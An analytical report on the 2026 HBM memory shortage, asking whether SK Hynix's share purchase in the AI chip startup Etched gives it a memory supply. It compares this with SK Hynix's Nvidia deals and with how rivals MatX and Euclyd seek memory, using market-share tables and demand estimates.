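The investment probably can't secure memory for Etched by itself. Etched has to buy HBM during a severe shortage, and neither it nor SK Hynix has announced a supply contract between them. The day after Etched named SK Hynix as an investor, SK Hynix's parent group announced a far larger partnership with Nvidia that includes memory. Etched's first racks need so little HBM that the company can probably find enough, but its plans for 2027 would take much more.

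### The HBM shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix has led the market for years, but Samsung is catching up. The table uses estimates collected by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

| Period | Measure | SK Hynix | Samsung | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue | 58% | 21% | Counterpoint |
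| Second quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue | 50% | 33% | Counterpoint |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | Bernstein |
| 2027 (forecast) | Share of gigabytes shipped | 39% | 41% | UBS |

The second-quarter shares leave about 17% for Micron. Bernstein's figures are rough because it estimated them from export statistics for the South Korean provinces where each company produces or packages HBM. Samsung gained partly because SK Hynix's HBM4 was late. The research firm TrendForce reported in June that a problem with data signals had delayed customers' approval of it, and that SK Hynix had switched some production to ordinary DRAM.

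In October SK Hynix told investors that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It had also finished negotiating volumes and prices for 2027, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* quotes the company as saying its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" for the next three years, but this includes demand still under negotiation. Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, so a new customer might still find room in 2028, but hardly any in 2027. The contracts usually run for five years, and customers pay deposits and agree to a price range, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

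HBM supply is hard to expand because HBM uses so much factory capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in servers. An HBM chip needs space for a wide interface and for the vertical connections through the stack, so it stores less data for its size. A fault in one layer can also ruin the whole stack. Suppose that an HBM chip needs twice the area per gigabyte, and that each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of surviving assembly. Then 0.97¹², or 69%, of the stacks work, and a working gigabyte of HBM uses

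2 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 2.9

times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

For every gigabyte of HBM it makes, SK Hynix gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which has become very profitable. Bernstein's $7.6 billion for HBM is only about a tenth of SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won, or roughly $78 billion. A company that wants HBM therefore competes with buyers of server memory as well as with Nvidia.

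Nvidia is short of HBM too. The Information reported that Nvidia has tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, a GPU due in late 2027 (summarized in 권, 2026, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). Nvidia had planned to give each GPU up to 1 TB of HBM, but some of the test versions have 192 or 256 GB, less than the current Rubin.

SK hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030. SemiAnalysis recently cut its forecast of 2028 HBM demand by about 30%, though it still expects demand to grow every year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

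### Two announcements in two days

SK Hynix and Nvidia were already working more closely before July. On 7 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop memory for AI servers, personal computers and robots. Nvidia said the agreement "supports supply" but gave no quantities.

Etched announced its Series C on 23 July. The next day, SK Group and Nvidia announced that they had signed letters of intent for a partnership worth more than $500 billion. According to NVIDIA (2026), SK Hynix's part of the partnership will give Nvidia a stable supply of next-generation memory, which the two companies will develop together.

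| | Etched, 23 July | Nvidia, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Purchase of shares | Letters of intent |
| Size | Part of $300 million | Over $500 billion, including data centers |
| Memory supply | None announced | Long-term, with no published volumes or prices |
| Joint development | None announced | HBM and other AI memory |

The $500 billion covers both memory purchases and a data center of up to two gigawatts that SK Telecom plans to build with Nvidia's hardware, so some of the money would flow from SK to Nvidia. At 200 kilowatts and $7 million per rack, two gigawatts would require 10,000 racks costing about $70 billion. That leaves room for very large memory purchases, but the companies have not published how the total is divided or how many years it covers.

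A letter of intent normally records what two companies plan to agree on, without obliging either to buy or sell. The July press release includes a disclaimer that nobody should rely on the release in connection with any contract or commitment. Nvidia's firmer commitments are probably in a separate supply contract. Money Today (2026) reported on 29 July that SK Hynix had concluded long-term agreements with more than ten customers, reportedly including Nvidia and Microsoft, and that these agreements carried stronger obligations to buy.

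Even those contracts are somewhat flexible. SK Hynix does not disclose their terms in its quarterly report, but says that volumes and delivery periods can change. Nvidia has told American regulators that it can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders.

The Etched investment is firmer in one sense, because SK Hynix bought shares. But buying shares doesn't oblige SK Hynix to deliver memory, or Etched to buy any. Neither Nvidia announcement mentions exclusivity, so SK Hynix appears free to supply Etched if it has HBM to spare.

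### How much SK Hynix depends on Nvidia

News reports often say that SK Hynix supplies about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4. The figure goes back to January 2026, when the South Korean news agency Yonhap cited unnamed sources on Nvidia's plans for its Vera Rubin systems. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026) puts the share close to 70%, up from earlier expectations of just over 50%. In June, The Next Web reported analysts' estimates of 60% to 70% for SK Hynix, 25% to 30% for Samsung and the rest for Micron.

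Yonhap's figure was a planned allocation from before the delay to SK Hynix's HBM4, so actual deliveries may well have been lower. JPMorgan projects that SK Hynix will supply 54% of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026). That projection includes older generations of HBM, so it doesn't directly contradict the January figure.

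The share of SK Hynix's HBM that goes to Nvidia matters more for Etched. Macquarie puts it at about 65%. The rest goes to other customers, including Nvidia's competitors, so Etched would not be the first Nvidia rival that SK Hynix has supplied.

SK Hynix depends on Nvidia for a much smaller share of its revenue than it did a year earlier. Its largest customer, presumably Nvidia, accounted for 14.8% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27% in the same period of 2025. Sales to that customer doubled, but SK Hynix's other sales grew faster as memory prices rose.

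Nvidia's share of the whole HBM market is shrinking too. TrendForce estimates it will fall from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. For 2027, Kim Dong-won of KB Securities expects Nvidia to account for 38% of demand, Google for 37% and AMD for 13%. That would leave only 12% for everyone else, including Amazon, Etched and the other startups. Etched therefore also has to compete for memory with Google and AMD, which would be ready to take whatever Nvidia gave up.

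### How much HBM a gigawatt of Etched systems needs

Etched aims to reach gigawatt scale in 2027 but has not disclosed how much HBM each chip has, so the table covers several amounts. As before, it uses a price of $15 per GB of HBM and, except in the Rubin row, 500,000 processors per gigawatt. The last column compares the resulting HBM cost with SK Hynix's annual HBM revenue, taken as $30.4 billion, four times Bernstein's third-quarter estimate.

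| Assumption | HBM for one gigawatt | Cost | Share of SK Hynix's HBM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 36 GB stacks per processor | 36 million GB | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| Four stacks per processor | 72 million GB | $1.1 billion | 4% |
| As much per kilowatt as a Rubin rack | 104 million GB | $1.6 billion | 5% |
| Eight stacks per processor | 144 million GB | $2.2 billion | 7% |

The $15 price is for HBM3E before the latest price rises. At $30, both the cost and the share in each row would double. SK Hynix's output should grow in 2027, which would lower the shares somewhat.

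SK Hynix's customers already want twice what it can make, so even a few percent may be hard to spare. In the last row, Etched would need four million stacks of HBM. If each gigabyte of HBM takes the capacity for three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, those stacks would displace 432 million GB of DRAM, enough for 27 million laptops with 16 GB each.

Etched would also have difficulty paying for the memory. The $2.2 billion in the last row is more than the $1.9 billion Etched had raised by August, and suppliers now ask for money in advance. If SK Hynix required a 20% deposit, Etched would need about $430 million before its customers paid for the finished racks.

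Etched's announced orders would need far less HBM. Its $1 billion in contracts might buy about 140 racks. With eight stacks per processor, those racks would need about four million GB of HBM, costing $60 million, or 0.2% of SK Hynix's annual HBM revenue. A supplier could provide that much to a new customer without noticeably disappointing Nvidia. In August Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said the company was "sprinting on scaling production for the rest of our customers", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). HBM becomes a serious obstacle only if production grows well beyond the announced orders.

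### A hedge against Nvidia

SK Hynix may have invested in Etched to protect itself in case Nvidia loses customers or moves more of its orders to Samsung. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and investors in Korean chip companies feared that the disruption would reduce HBM orders. Nvidia has since raised its sales forecasts, but SK Hynix still has good reason to look for other customers because it sells 65% of its HBM to Nvidia.

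Etched is too small to make much difference, though. Even a gigawatt of its systems, on the highest estimate above, would replace only about a ninth of what SK Hynix sells to Nvidia. Google and AMD would be much better protection.

Samsung's recent agreements are a better example of a hedge. In July it signed a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs. The companies expect their cooperation to be worth more than $200 billion over five years. AMD has also named Samsung a preferred supplier of HBM4 for its next accelerator. KB Securities expects Nvidia to take only 35% of Samsung's HBM in 2027.

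### An investment with no memory attached

The public record is most consistent with a small stake that does not affect Etched's memory supply. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation to Scale Production* (2026), an edited version of Etched's press release, lists SK Hynix only as a participant. Etched has not disclosed an HBM contract or a supplier for its current chip.

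By contrast, Micron and Anthropic announced Micron's investment alongside a multiyear contract for Micron to supply HBM, DRAM and storage drives, according to The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal*. They also agreed to design memory systems together. Etched would have had a strong reason to announce a similar contract, since it was trying to convince customers that it could deliver racks in large numbers.

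But Anthropic is a much bigger customer, and SK Hynix has not named its 14 long-term customers. The companies may also have agreed on memory before July, in which case the investment would not have come with a new contract. The lack of an announcement is decent evidence against a large supply deal tied to the shares, and weak evidence against a small order.

Even without a supply deal, the shares could still give SK Hynix early knowledge of what inference chips will need.

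### A place in the queue

Etched may have hoped that SK Hynix, as a shareholder, would treat it better than it treats ordinary new customers. But a buyer normally secures memory by giving the supplier money, and in this deal SK Hynix, the supplier, gave money to Etched. SK Hynix's stake of at most about 1.5% is also too small for it to gain much by favoring Etched over a customer that pays more.

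Large technology companies have offered to pay for dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Reuters report summarized in Particle.news' *Big Tech Offers to Fund SK Hynix Fabs and EUV Gear*. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that SK Hynix had essentially no spare capacity to set aside for anyone. SK Hynix said it was considering new kinds of contract. If SK Hynix has little to offer companies that would pay for its factories, Etched cannot expect a large allocation just because SK Hynix owns a few of its shares.

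Small orders should be easier for Etched to secure. SK Hynix can sell every stack it makes, so it would lose almost nothing by selling a few to Etched at the market price. When planning capacity, SK Hynix also checks customers' finances before counting on their demand. A startup would usually look risky, but SK Hynix must have studied Etched's business before investing. That could help Etched persuade SK Hynix that its orders are real.

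Timing limits even this advantage. Etched shipped its first rack in July, so it already has an HBM supplier. If that supplier is SK Hynix, the investment might help Etched get more of the same memory. If it is Samsung or Micron, SK Hynix's HBM would first have to pass tests with Etched's chip. Since SK Hynix finished its 2027 negotiations by October, Etched either already has an undisclosed allocation for that year or has to hope that another customer gives some up.

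### How MatX and Euclyd seek memory

MatX has discussed a joint venture with Coatue, a cash-rich investor, to help pay for manufacturing capacity and memory, according to a report by The Information cited by Newcomer. MatX plans to keep most of a model's weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, so its need for HBM depends mostly on how many users its customers serve and how long their conversations are.

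Such a venture could pay deposits years before MatX sells its chips, leaving MatX's own money for engineering. But the venture would risk a loss if memory prices fell before MatX used the memory it had bought. Coatue's money would make MatX a more credible customer, but Coatue makes no memory, so MatX would still need a supplier with HBM to sell.

The Dutch startup Euclyd has a closer tie to a memory maker than Etched does. Samsung co-led its funding round of more than €200 million in September, and Samsung's chipmaking division manufactured its first chip, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). Samsung could in principle make Euclyd's processors, supply their memory and package the two together. Etched relies on TSMC for its processors and must get its HBM from another company.

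Euclyd plans to put 32 TB of memory in each 125-kilowatt rack. A gigawatt of these racks would hold 256 million GB, about two and a half times as much as a gigawatt of Rubin racks. Euclyd has not announced a memory supply contract with Samsung, so its supply is not secure either. But it has time to negotiate because it doesn't plan full production until 2028. Etched, by contrast, wants to expand in 2027, and SK Hynix has already settled its HBM sales for that year.
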